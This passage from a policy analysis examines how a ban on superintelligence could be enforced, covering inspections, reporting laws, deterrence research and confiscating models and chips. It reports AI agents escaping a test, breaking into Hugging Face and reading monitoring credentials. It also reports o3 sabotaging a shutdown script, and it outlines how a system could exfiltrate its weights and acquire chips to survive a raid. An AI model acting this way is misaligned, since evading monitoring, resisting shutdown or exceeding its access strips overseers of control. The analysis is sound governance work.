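| 25 | Send inspectors to enter premises, copy records and test the AI system | Reasonable suspicion of a main offence, unless the company already has monitoring duties |
| 26 | Order a company to suspend an activity | Reasonable belief that it has broken or will probably break the law, and that continuing could contribute to superintelligence |
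| 27 | Order a company to keep data and equipment | Reasonable belief that they may be relevant |
| 29 | Give emergency directions for up to six months at a time | Reasonable belief that a precursor skill is near a level that threatens British security, and that the direction is necessary |

Section 25 provides for "challenge inspections", named after the short-notice inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher points out that no country has ever used its right to demand one under the convention. Britain could inspect a company in London more easily than one government can demand entry to another's laboratories, and the draft doesn't require a warrant. Inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch, so its engineers couldn't learn the questions. However, this section wouldn't let inspectors enter a private home, and eight chips would fit in a garage. Obstructing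 an inspection carries at most two years in prison, so a manager who faces a life sentence for what inspectors would find might choose to obstruct them.

Emergency directions are the most useful of these powers, because ministers could issue them without showing that anybody had broken the law. If Larkfield reported that its model could break into banks, and ministers thought this endangered the country, they could stop the training that day and leave the question of recklessness for later. They would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, and explain any renewal of the direction to Parliament.

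But speed after discovery makes little difference if discovery is slow. In the earlier example, reducing the authorities' response time from a month to a day would raise their chance of stopping Larkfield only from 59 to 60 percent. If they instead found as many projects in two and a half years as they had in five, the chance would rise to 83 percent. The American bill puts more effort into discovery, because its new department would monitor leading AI systems throughout their life cycles, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

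### Reporting laws, and the summer of 2026

Three American states require, or soon will require, AI developers to report some of the information that investigators would need. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a normal deadline of 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, the first to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

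These laws would expose accidents better than deliberate violations. A reporting deadline starts when the developer learns something has gone wrong, so it may never start for a company secretly building superintelligence if the company thinks the work is going well. Annual audits don't depend on the company admitting a problem, but a four-month training run could start and finish between two of them.

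In the summer of 2026, even companies not planning to break any law were slow to recognise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the escape of its AI agents. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same message board, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers around 11 July.

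Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were its own models and that its security team had also noticed the activity. That was about ten days after the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face...*. Axios reported that the agents had also read login details for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. A more capable system might use such details to switch the monitoring off.

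If New York's law had been in force, and OpenAI had treated the June alert as a critical safety incident, the company would have had to report it by 30 June, well before the attack. But the staff on duty didn't think the alert was serious enough to stop a test, so they probably wouldn't have reported it to the state either.

The AI Security Institute did better at detecting its own incident. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the agents it was testing began acting without permission on 25 July. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. They shut the tests down within about an hour and later disclosed the incident themselves. They found it through general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the tests live. OpenAI disclosed that on 29 July it learned of a separate incident from Irregular, a company that tests its models, in which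 a mistake had given models access to the internet.

Detection within three days would be fast enough to stop a training run that lasts for months, and detection within several weeks might be. But nobody at OpenAI or the institute was trying to hide these incidents, and the agents were caught because they sent data out or broke into other people's computers. A company training a model on its own chips needn't do either, so there would be no outside company like Hugging Face to report it.

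## Do penalties deter the people who might build it?

If nobody outside a company would notice a secret project, a ban has to rely on people deciding not to start one. Supporters of the British and American bills expect the threat of a long prison sentence to deter them. It probably would deter most of the industry's staff, but it is less likely to deter somebody who expects an enormous reward. Research on other crimes suggests that adding years to the sentence wouldn't help much.

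### Weighing the prize against the sentence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. Criminals, as Becker (1974) argues in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original essay, have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits. A person commits a crime if it offers more expected utility than the best legal alternative. Utility is how much somebody values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the crime brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum f, the expected utility of the crime is

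p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk, this equals Y − pf. The crime is then worth committing if it pays better than honest work by more than pf, the chance of conviction multiplied by the severity of the punishment.

Suppose Larkfield's chief executive owns 5 percent of the company and believes that superintelligence would make it worth £1 trillion, and her stake £50 billion. She gives a secret project a 20 percent chance of working if nobody interferes, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the authorities will stop it and convict her first. Life in prison would be as bad for her as losing £20 billion. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.2 × £50 billion, or £9 billion, and her expected loss is 0.1 × £20 billion, or £2 billion, so she goes ahead.

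Parliament couldn't deter the chief executive with a harsher sentence, because she would have to find it as bad as losing £90 billion, and life in prison is already the maximum. But she would give up if the chance of conviction rose above one in three. Detection also has an advantage that Becker's formula leaves out. His offender keeps the gain from the crime, Y, even after conviction, whereas she would lose the prize along with her freedom.

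Becker noticed that a government could save money by convicting very few people and punishing them extremely harshly, if offenders were indifferent to risk. A ban with life sentences and hardly any inspectors would follow that logic. But Becker also cited evidence that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, which in his model means that they enjoy risk. He was asking "how many offenses should be permitted", given what it costs to prevent them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think the answer is none, so they have much less reason to economise on inspectors.

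### Longer sentences and likelier arrests

Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who reviewed this research in 2013, argues in *Deterrence* that the certainty of arrest deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment.

He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Two covered young Americans reaching the age at which they are tried in adult courts, which impose much harsher sentences. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18. In a national survey, young men put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car about 5 percentage points higher once they reached that age, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently. A third study found no apparent effect from longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia.

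California's "three strikes" law deterred some people. Those with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, and police arrested them about 20 percent less often than similar people with only one. The cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid fines, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail made people much more likely to pay.

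Nagin concludes that lengthening a short prison sentence can deter people, but that lengthening an already long one has little or possibly no effect. Later reviews broadly agree. Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to good lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. A review from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which reproduced many of the original studies, found that the prospect of prison generally deters little crime at current levels of punishment.

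Building superintelligence currently carries no penalty, so a prison sentence of a few years could be a significant deterrent. The choice between the American bill's 20 years and the British draft's life term probably matters very little. If Parliament had to choose, stronger inspection powers would be worth accepting a shorter maximum sentence.

The finding about legal jobs is encouraging too, since AI specialists have some of the best jobs in the world. Nagin explains that arrest matters so much because people can lose their reputation, friends and income whatever sentence follows. This is also encouraging, because a chief executive has more of these to lose than a car thief.

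However, these studies mostly concern street crime, often committed by young men who may not know the maximum sentence, whereas an executive with a legal department would know it. Police also deter crime partly by being visible, and they don't patrol private data centres. The nearest equivalent would be an inspector who visited every month.

### Companies and their executives

Corporate crime is a closer comparison, but the evidence is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) covers 265 studies of laws, penalties, inspections and other legal measures. Some were experiments or surveys that asked people how they would act in an imaginary situation, and others compared the records of real companies.

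They could calculate 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. The table gives some of the averages from studies that compared people or companies at a single point in time. These averages are correlations, so zero means no relationship and a positive number means less crime.

| Measure | Studied in | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
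|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Even the largest of these correlations, 0.11, accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Eight other studies, which compared groups of companies instead of calculating correlations, found that regulatory policy had a large deterrent effect, so the result depends heavily on the method. Most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies, and badly designed studies tended to find more deterrence than good ones. Researchers therefore had not found good evidence that punishing companies works, though the review doesn't show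 that it fails.

A follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), combined 80 effects from 58 studies and again found that only a combination of measures consistently deterred corporate crime. This favours the American bill's mix of charters, monitoring and prison over a law that relies on prosecution alone.

Part of the trouble with prosecution is that companies and executives often commit fraud without being caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002, because the extra scrutiny those clients received after the collapse exposed frauds that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

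Prosecutors then have to win the cases they bring. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, examined three financial scandals, including the sale of mortgage investments before the 2008 crash. Nearly 60 criminal cases led to 13 prison sentences. More than a dozen prosecutions over the BP oil spill, General Motors' faulty ignition switches, Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had led to one prison sentence. American federal prosecutors convict almost everyone they charge, so this record is unusually poor.

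If a third of AI violations were discovered and 13 in 60 of those led to prison, the chance of prison would be about 7 percent. The two figures come from different crimes, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the chief executive's estimate of 10 percent look reasonable.

Buell doesn't think lazy or timid prosecutors explain the record. Intent is easiest to prove against the junior staff who did the work, but jurors often sympathise with them as scapegoats who were only doing their jobs. Proof gets harder with each step up the company. Research summarised by the University of Virginia's Darden business school found that executives were 23 percent less likely to face criminal prosecution than other people who had committed similar white-collar crimes. Superintelligence might be an easier case, because a chief executive would have to approve such a large project, but the defence could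 still dispute what she thought she was approving. Buell considers effective regulation in advance more important than additional prosecutions.

Companies can also weaken a penalty aimed at their managers. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company whose shareholders profit when it breaks the law, even after the expected fines. If the government fines the manager instead, the shareholders can give the manager a bigger stake in the profits or promise to cover the fine. A company can also pay managers more for risking prison, though it can't serve the sentence for them.

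In the same model, reducing penalties for companies that report themselves can increase the harm, because it makes misconduct more profitable until the company reports it. The British draft has less of this problem, since its self-reporting scheme covers only accidents at companies that took the required precautions.

Dissolution is a serious threat to a company with other business to protect, but a start-up that exists only to build superintelligence would have little to lose by defying the ban.

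### Scientists who break a prohibition

The closest comparison for a researcher is the case of He Jiankui, whose experiment produced gene-edited twins in 2018. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Chinese rules had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but attached no specific criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

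No one else's experiment seems to have led to a confirmed birth since then. Fear of prison is only one possible reason. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and his university dismissed him before the trial. Editing can also damage an embryo's DNA in unintended ways, and most parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Other doctors therefore had little to gain by copying him, whereas a successful superintelligence project would give everyone else a strong reason to try.

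The temptation may grow as embryo editing improves. In June 2026, Tangermann reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage (*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

The sentence also did not make everyone in Chinese gene editing open about their failures. McCarthy (2026) reported in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that a leading medical university was investigating in July the undisclosed death of a young girl in an experimental trial. Her condition was not life-threatening, and the scientist was later fired, CBS News reported in *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. This was a therapy for a child rather than an attempt to create an edited baby, so it doesn't show that the ban on edited babies failed.

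The Chemical Weapons Convention makes wider use of criminal law. Every member must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Britain's maximum penalty is life in prison. In 2015 a London court sentenced a Liverpool man to eight years for trying to buy the poison ricin online from an undercover FBI agent.

Private chemical attacks have been rare since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but they were rare before it too. The convention's members also inspect chemical plants and track some of the ingredients, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of prison contributes. MIRI's proposed treaty would similarly combine criminal law with inspections, though its inspectors would count chips.

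### Governments and their leaders

Criminal penalties do little to deter a government that is responsible for enforcing them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators found that its government used sarin in 2017. Other countries can respond with sanctions or threats of sabotage, but criminal penalties can apply only to the individuals in charge.

The International Criminal Court provides some evidence on whether penalties deter. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) used statistics to test whether governments and rebel groups killed fewer civilians where the state had joined the Court or passed its own laws against the crimes the Court prosecutes, and where the Court had been active. They concluded that the Court can deter some governments, and rebels who want to look legitimate. They suggest that part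 of the deterrence is social, because leaders who need support at home or abroad don't want a reputation for atrocities.

Jo and Simmons later corrected an error that had duplicated some data on rebels. The error did not affect the findings on governments. A more serious objection is that states choose whether to join, so those that join may already have been planning to behave better. Critics writing for OpenGlobalRights called the methods in an earlier version of the study "shaky" and thought any effect was far smaller than Jo and Simmons suggested.

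The threat can fail because leaders don't know it applies to them. Kenya joined the Court in 2005. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Lessons from Kenya*, former government advisers and others said in interviews that political leaders didn't realise at the time that they could end up in The Hague. One interviewee recalled an expectation that the Court would deal only with "the worst of the worst". More than a thousand people died in violence after the December 2007 election. The Court charged Uhuru Kenyatta, who then became president, and the prosecutor dropped the case in 2014 for lack of evidence.

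AI executives and the ministers who support them could easily make the same mistake. Hardly any of them see themselves as criminals, let alone as people who endanger humanity. A ban might therefore deter very few of them until someone had gone to prison for breaking it, and the ban's supporters fear that the first violation might destroy humanity before anyone could be punished.

If Jo and Simmons are right, making violations of the ban an international crime would most deter governments that depend on the approval of others. A small country might refuse to host Larkfield rather than lose aid and trade. The United States and China depend on other countries' approval much less, and neither accepts the Court's authority.

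### People who don't fear punishment

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, believed that the world was about to end in a catastrophic war and decided to make chemical weapons. Its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least thirteen and injuring thousands. Japan had the death penalty for murder at the time, and in 2018 it hanged the sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, and twelve of his followers. The sect included trained chemists and doctors with good careers open to them, but neither those careers nor the threat of execution kept them from breaking the law.

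Asahara did respond to the risk of discovery. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the sect's compound. The sect then destroyed most of its stock and dismantled its equipment. When it decided to attack the subway, it had to make a new batch in a hurry, and the sarin was so impure that it killed far fewer people than it might have.

But the sect attacked the subway because it had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings and hoped to disrupt the raid. A group close to finishing a superintelligent system might similarly rush to switch it on after learning that inspectors were coming. Investigators would have to arrive without warning and stop the project immediately, so the threat of a heavy sentence would not be enough.

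Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but did not pass the criminal law the treaty required until after the subway attack. An earlier law might not have deterred Asahara, but it would have given the police another reason to raid the compound once they found the traces of sarin.

### What the builders believe

Few AI developers resemble Asahara, but many want more from superintelligence than money. The chief executive's calculation treated £50 billion as fifty times as good as £1 billion, but most rich people don't value money that way. A more realistic calculation scores how good each possible life would be for her, with prison at 0 and an ordinary law-abiding life at 100.

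Let V be the value she puts on success and A the value of obeying the law. The secret project still has a one-in-five chance of success if nobody stops it, and if it fails unnoticed she is no worse off than if she had obeyed. If p is the chance that the authorities stop the project and imprison her, the law deters her when

(1 − p) × (0.2V + 0.8A) < A

The scores in the table are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on what someone believes.

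| Possible violator | Value of success | Value of obeying | Chance of prison needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff researcher with other job offers | 102 | 100 | 0.4% |
| Rich executive who wants more money | 110 | 100 | 2% |
| Executive who fears a rival will build it first | 110 | 60 | 14% |
| Executive who expects it to cure most diseases | 200 | 100 | 17% |
| Executive who believes both | 200 | 60 | 32% |
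| Ideologue who values it above everything else | 1,000 | 100 | 64% |

An executive who thinks the system is safe is hard to deter, because she sees the ban as a mistake that lets people die by delaying cures. She may feel morally obliged to break it, and may expect a jury or a grateful government to forgive her once the cures arrive. The recklessness offence is aimed at people like her, but it deters her less because she doesn't think she is taking a risk.

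Fear of a rival makes obeying the law less attractive. In the table, someone who expects a rival to build superintelligence values a law-abiding life at only 60, and the chance of prison needed to deter her rises from 2 to 14 percent. If she believed the law would stop the rival too, the chance needed would fall back to 2 percent. This is a strong argument for an international agreement, even one with modest penalties, and for publishing inspection results so that competitors can see that their rivals have stopped.

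Some people might expect that finishing a banned system would put them beyond the law's reach, so only the chance of being caught before then would deter them. Even if the chief executive were jailed, she could hope that her colleagues would finish the system and get her out. The threat of arresting leaders therefore deters such people only if the arrests would also stop the project.

In the earlier example, the authorities had a 59 percent chance of discovering Larkfield's secret project in time. If discovery reliably led to prison, that chance would deter everyone in the table except the ideologue. The financial prosecutions suggest that discovery would not reliably lead to prison.

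### The people a leader depends on

A ban can work without deterring every leader. Larkfield's chief executive can't build superintelligence without specialists, investors and chip suppliers, who all stand to gain much less than she does. A bank is unlikely to risk prosecution for a few million pounds in fees, particularly under the American bill, which would make it a crime to fund the work.

The law can also influence staff who don't expect to go to prison. In *Battle for Our Souls*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2023) use psychological evidence that people care about others to argue that law deters by expressing society's condemnation as well as by threatening sanctions. That fits the supporters' argument that a ban would make it easier for staff to refuse the work.

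Refusals also make a secret harder to keep, so the law might expose a leader whom it could never deter. Suppose the chief executive needs 20 specialists. If half the people she approaches refuse, she has to ask 40 and gets 20 refusals. If the law leads 90 percent to refuse, she has to ask 200 and gets 180 refusals. If each person who refuses has a 1 percent chance of reporting her, the chance of at least one report rises from 18 percent to 84 percent.

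This seems the best argument that criminal penalties would work, but a determined leader has ways around it, such as paying specialists to take the risk. If a specialist would pay £10 million to avoid a prison sentence and had a 2 percent chance of receiving it, an extra £200,000 would make up for the risk on average. Leading AI researchers already earn far more than that. Most people would want a larger premium for risking prison, but a well-funded company could afford one.

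Suppliers can't refuse to help with a crime they don't know about. Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through front companies, and a secret AI project could buy chips for what looked like an ordinary cloud business. A government can also promise its researchers immunity and tell them the work is a patriotic duty, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

A leader can also choose to recruit only people who already share her beliefs, as Asahara did. That limits her to a small team, which is a serious handicap as long as building a leading model takes hundreds of people. The handicap will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, because she could then finish the work with a few friends.

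## Can a violation be undone?

If a chief executive and a few friends finished a forbidden system, the authorities would have to take it away. Courts already confiscate smugglers' boats and forgers' printing presses. Confiscation takes the profit out of the crime, stops the offender from carrying on and removes anything dangerous in itself. Police can do all of this with a printing press in an afternoon, but if they seize a disk holding an AI model, they can't tell whether there is another copy somewhere else.

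### What the two bills would take

Under section 17 of ControlAI's draft, a court that convicts someone of developing or deploying superintelligence must order the forfeiture of every relevant "development or deployment artefact". The term covers finished and partly trained models, training data, source code, research records and hardware, along with any copy, derivative or backup. The court must then order all of it destroyed, except items that investigators need to keep.

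Taking the hardware makes sense, because a company that lost only its weights could start training again the next day. Destroying it makes less sense, because ten thousand H100 chips cost about $310 million at 2025 prices and would be harmless in a hospital or university. The draft also has no exception for innocent owners, so a cloud company that rented chips to Larkfield might lose them even if it didn't know how Larkfield was using them.

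A bigger problem is that forfeiture happens only after a conviction, and serious criminal cases in England often take more than a year to reach a verdict. Until then, ministers could order Larkfield to stop using the model. They could also order it to preserve evidence, but that would leave the weights with the people under investigation. An emergency direction might solve this, because it can require any step that ministers consider necessary and proportionate, such as moving the weights to a secure site.

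The definition of an artefact also has a gap, because it covers only items used in or produced by the development of "an ASI system", meaning a superintelligent one. If a jury convicted Larkfield of recklessness over a model that was only good at hacking, the company's lawyers could argue that no such system was under development, so there was nothing to forfeit. A judge might reject that argument, but Parliament could easily close the gap by adding attempts to the definition.

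The American bill would instead have its new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other systems, according to Sanders and Casar's summary. The summary doesn't require a conviction first, so the department could presumably act sooner than a British court. It also doesn't explain how to remove a capability.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, deliberately reduced the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, before it published the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The model was still good at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June. Moonshot may have made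 the model weaker than it would have been, but a department charged with removing the ability would have to reduce it much further.

### Orders to delete a model

For several years, American regulators have ordered companies to destroy AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo-storage company Everalbum of using customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. A 2021 settlement gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had built even partly from that data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted them, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

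The evidence for this deletion came from Paravision itself. The order required sworn statements and a compliance report, according to an FTC letter about the case. Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, so the statements are decent evidence that Paravision deleted the models it knew about, but much weaker evidence that no employee had kept one. Paravision also stayed in the face-recognition business, since the order didn't take away what its engineers had learned.

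A 2026 case depended even more on trusting the company. The dating site OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March, Clarifai confirmed that it had deleted the photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. But Clarifai certified only the deletion of the photos to the FTC, and told the office of a member of Congress that it had deleted the models, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything, and any profits from the models could date back up to twelve years.

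The FTC has used these orders quite freely. Its 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required deleting models even though their use was "not the real issue", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). A 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on shoppers, extended deletion to other companies, according to Acuris' *FTC’s Rite Aid Order*. This extension is a useful precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because a laboratory's suppliers and customers may also have copies of its models.

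However, the FTC mainly wants to take away the profit. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, and her co-authors wrote in 2021, as quoted by Mondaq, that companies that collect data illegally shouldn't profit from it or from any algorithm built with it. A hidden copy barely interferes with that aim, since a company can't openly sell a product it has sworn to destroy, but it would defeat an attempt to get rid of a dangerous system.

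### Seizing the chips

Chips are easier to confiscate, because each chip is in only one place and officers can count them. American prosecutors have already brought cases against people who smuggle AI chips to China. In October 2025, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Investigators in the wider case seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

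Even if all $50 million came from Hsu's shipments, chips worth about $110 million may have got through. That would buy around 3,500 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about eleven months. In another case, 400 older chips reached China before the authorities stopped two later shipments. The US Department of Justice then sought forfeiture of 50 chips. An American court can't recover the 400, and destroying the 50 wouldn't undo any training already done on the others.

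These seizures are small next to the estimated trade. Trade data suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. The $50 million would be less than 2 percent of that. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, nearly twice as much as Hsu's scheme moved.

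### What a seizure leaves behind

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*). The compressed version fits on a portable disk, and a fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it abroad in under 20 minutes.

Running the model is harder. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the compressed weights takes at least 18 of them, which cost over half a million dollars. A thief could keep a copy in a drawer but would need a small data centre to make much use of it. Chip controls therefore still have some value after a theft, at least until someone produces a smaller model with the same capabilities.

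If a developer publishes a model's weights, seizure can't undo the release. AISI points out that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall it. ControlAI's draft would require the forfeiture of "any copy", but British police can't seize every copy that people have downloaded around the world.

A court can confiscate research records, but the engineers will still know what they learned. A training method is also far smaller than the weights it produces, so a spy could email its main points. The AI Futures Project is a group that forecasts AI progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if American companies soon train an AI able to replace their own researchers, China could probably steal the training method, and possibly the weights as well.

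A trial could spread knowledge of the method further, because defence experts would need to examine the system. Rivals would also learn from a conviction that the method was worth prosecuting.

### How soon others would catch up

Even if the police destroyed every copy and nobody leaked the method, somebody else might build an equivalent system. The best evidence of how long that would take is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

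In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models of 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison in May with its own index of general ability. Two other estimates cover only hacking: one by AISI and one that Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

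| Estimate | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best model overall (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
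| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer gap on secret questions suggests that some open-weight developers prepare their models for the public tests, so the three-month estimate may be too short. But all of these estimates are shorter than the typical wait for a serious criminal trial. If Larkfield had the world's best model and the police arrested its managers today, anybody might be able to download an equally capable model before a judge could order Larkfield's copy destroyed.

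Closed competitors could reach the same capabilities sooner. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. Seizing either company's model would have left the other's in service.

The delay may well be longer after the seizure of a secret system. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a score privately before they release anything, so a secret system could be further ahead than these gaps imply. Open-weight developers also couldn't study a secret model's outputs, as they can with closed models that the public uses. And the gaps come from years of small improvements, so they may not show how quickly anyone could copy a sudden leap. A seizure would still probably gain months rather than decades, unless the ban also stopped everyone else.

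### Whether one violation is final

Supporters of a ban worry about a system that people couldn't switch off. It might resist being shut down, copy itself to other computers, or improve so fast that a court order would come too late.

Forecasts by Lifland and colleagues suggest this could become a practical problem soon. Using METR's November estimate, they calculate that AI has raised the pace of AI progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. They all now expect that during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a laboratory would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They don't think companies are on track to make such AI researchers reliably follow human intentions, and they fear what will happen if these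 systems design their own successors.

If AI progress ran at 1.7 times its historical pace, a year spent waiting for a trial would bring about 20 months of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace it would bring ten years' worth. By the time a court ordered the destruction of the system on trial, the company might have replaced it several times.

The forecast deserves some caution. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. This is a reason both to take the speed-up seriously and to doubt the model. The methods in the update put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028.

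There is some evidence of the other dangerous behaviours. In experiments by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to switch it off, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July as a complete cyberattack carried out without human help. Both o3 and the agents could still be stopped.

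To survive a raid, a system would need to get its weights out of the building and find chips to run on, all without being noticed. It could get the weights out by hacking or by persuading an employee to carry out a disk. It could then rent chips, if it had money, or steal access to someone else's. ControlAI's list of precursor skills doesn't include the ability to copy itself or resist shutdown, although ministers could add both. The American summary does mention subverting shutdown commands. Self-copying, resisting shutdown and speeding up AI research are the abilities that most directly affect whether seizure would work, so they would be sensible priorities for testing.

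The argument that a violation can be undone starts from AI's uneven progress. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded in October that the models could not yet automate the organisation. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 completed the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. If progress stays gradual, the first systems that try to escape will probably be bad at it, and people will have a chance to learn from those failures.

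Some of that learning has begun. In late October a flood of serious software vulnerabilities led people to talk of a "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign of "the system working", since more people were trying to repair the internet. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The wait is short and the company can drop it at any time, but Anthropic's response shows that a laboratory can react to a warning before a catastrophe.

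Defenders can use AI as well. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself partly with an open-weight model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Delangue's argument also works best when the defenders' AI is about as good as the attacker's, and it wouldn't be if the attacker had a secret superintelligence.

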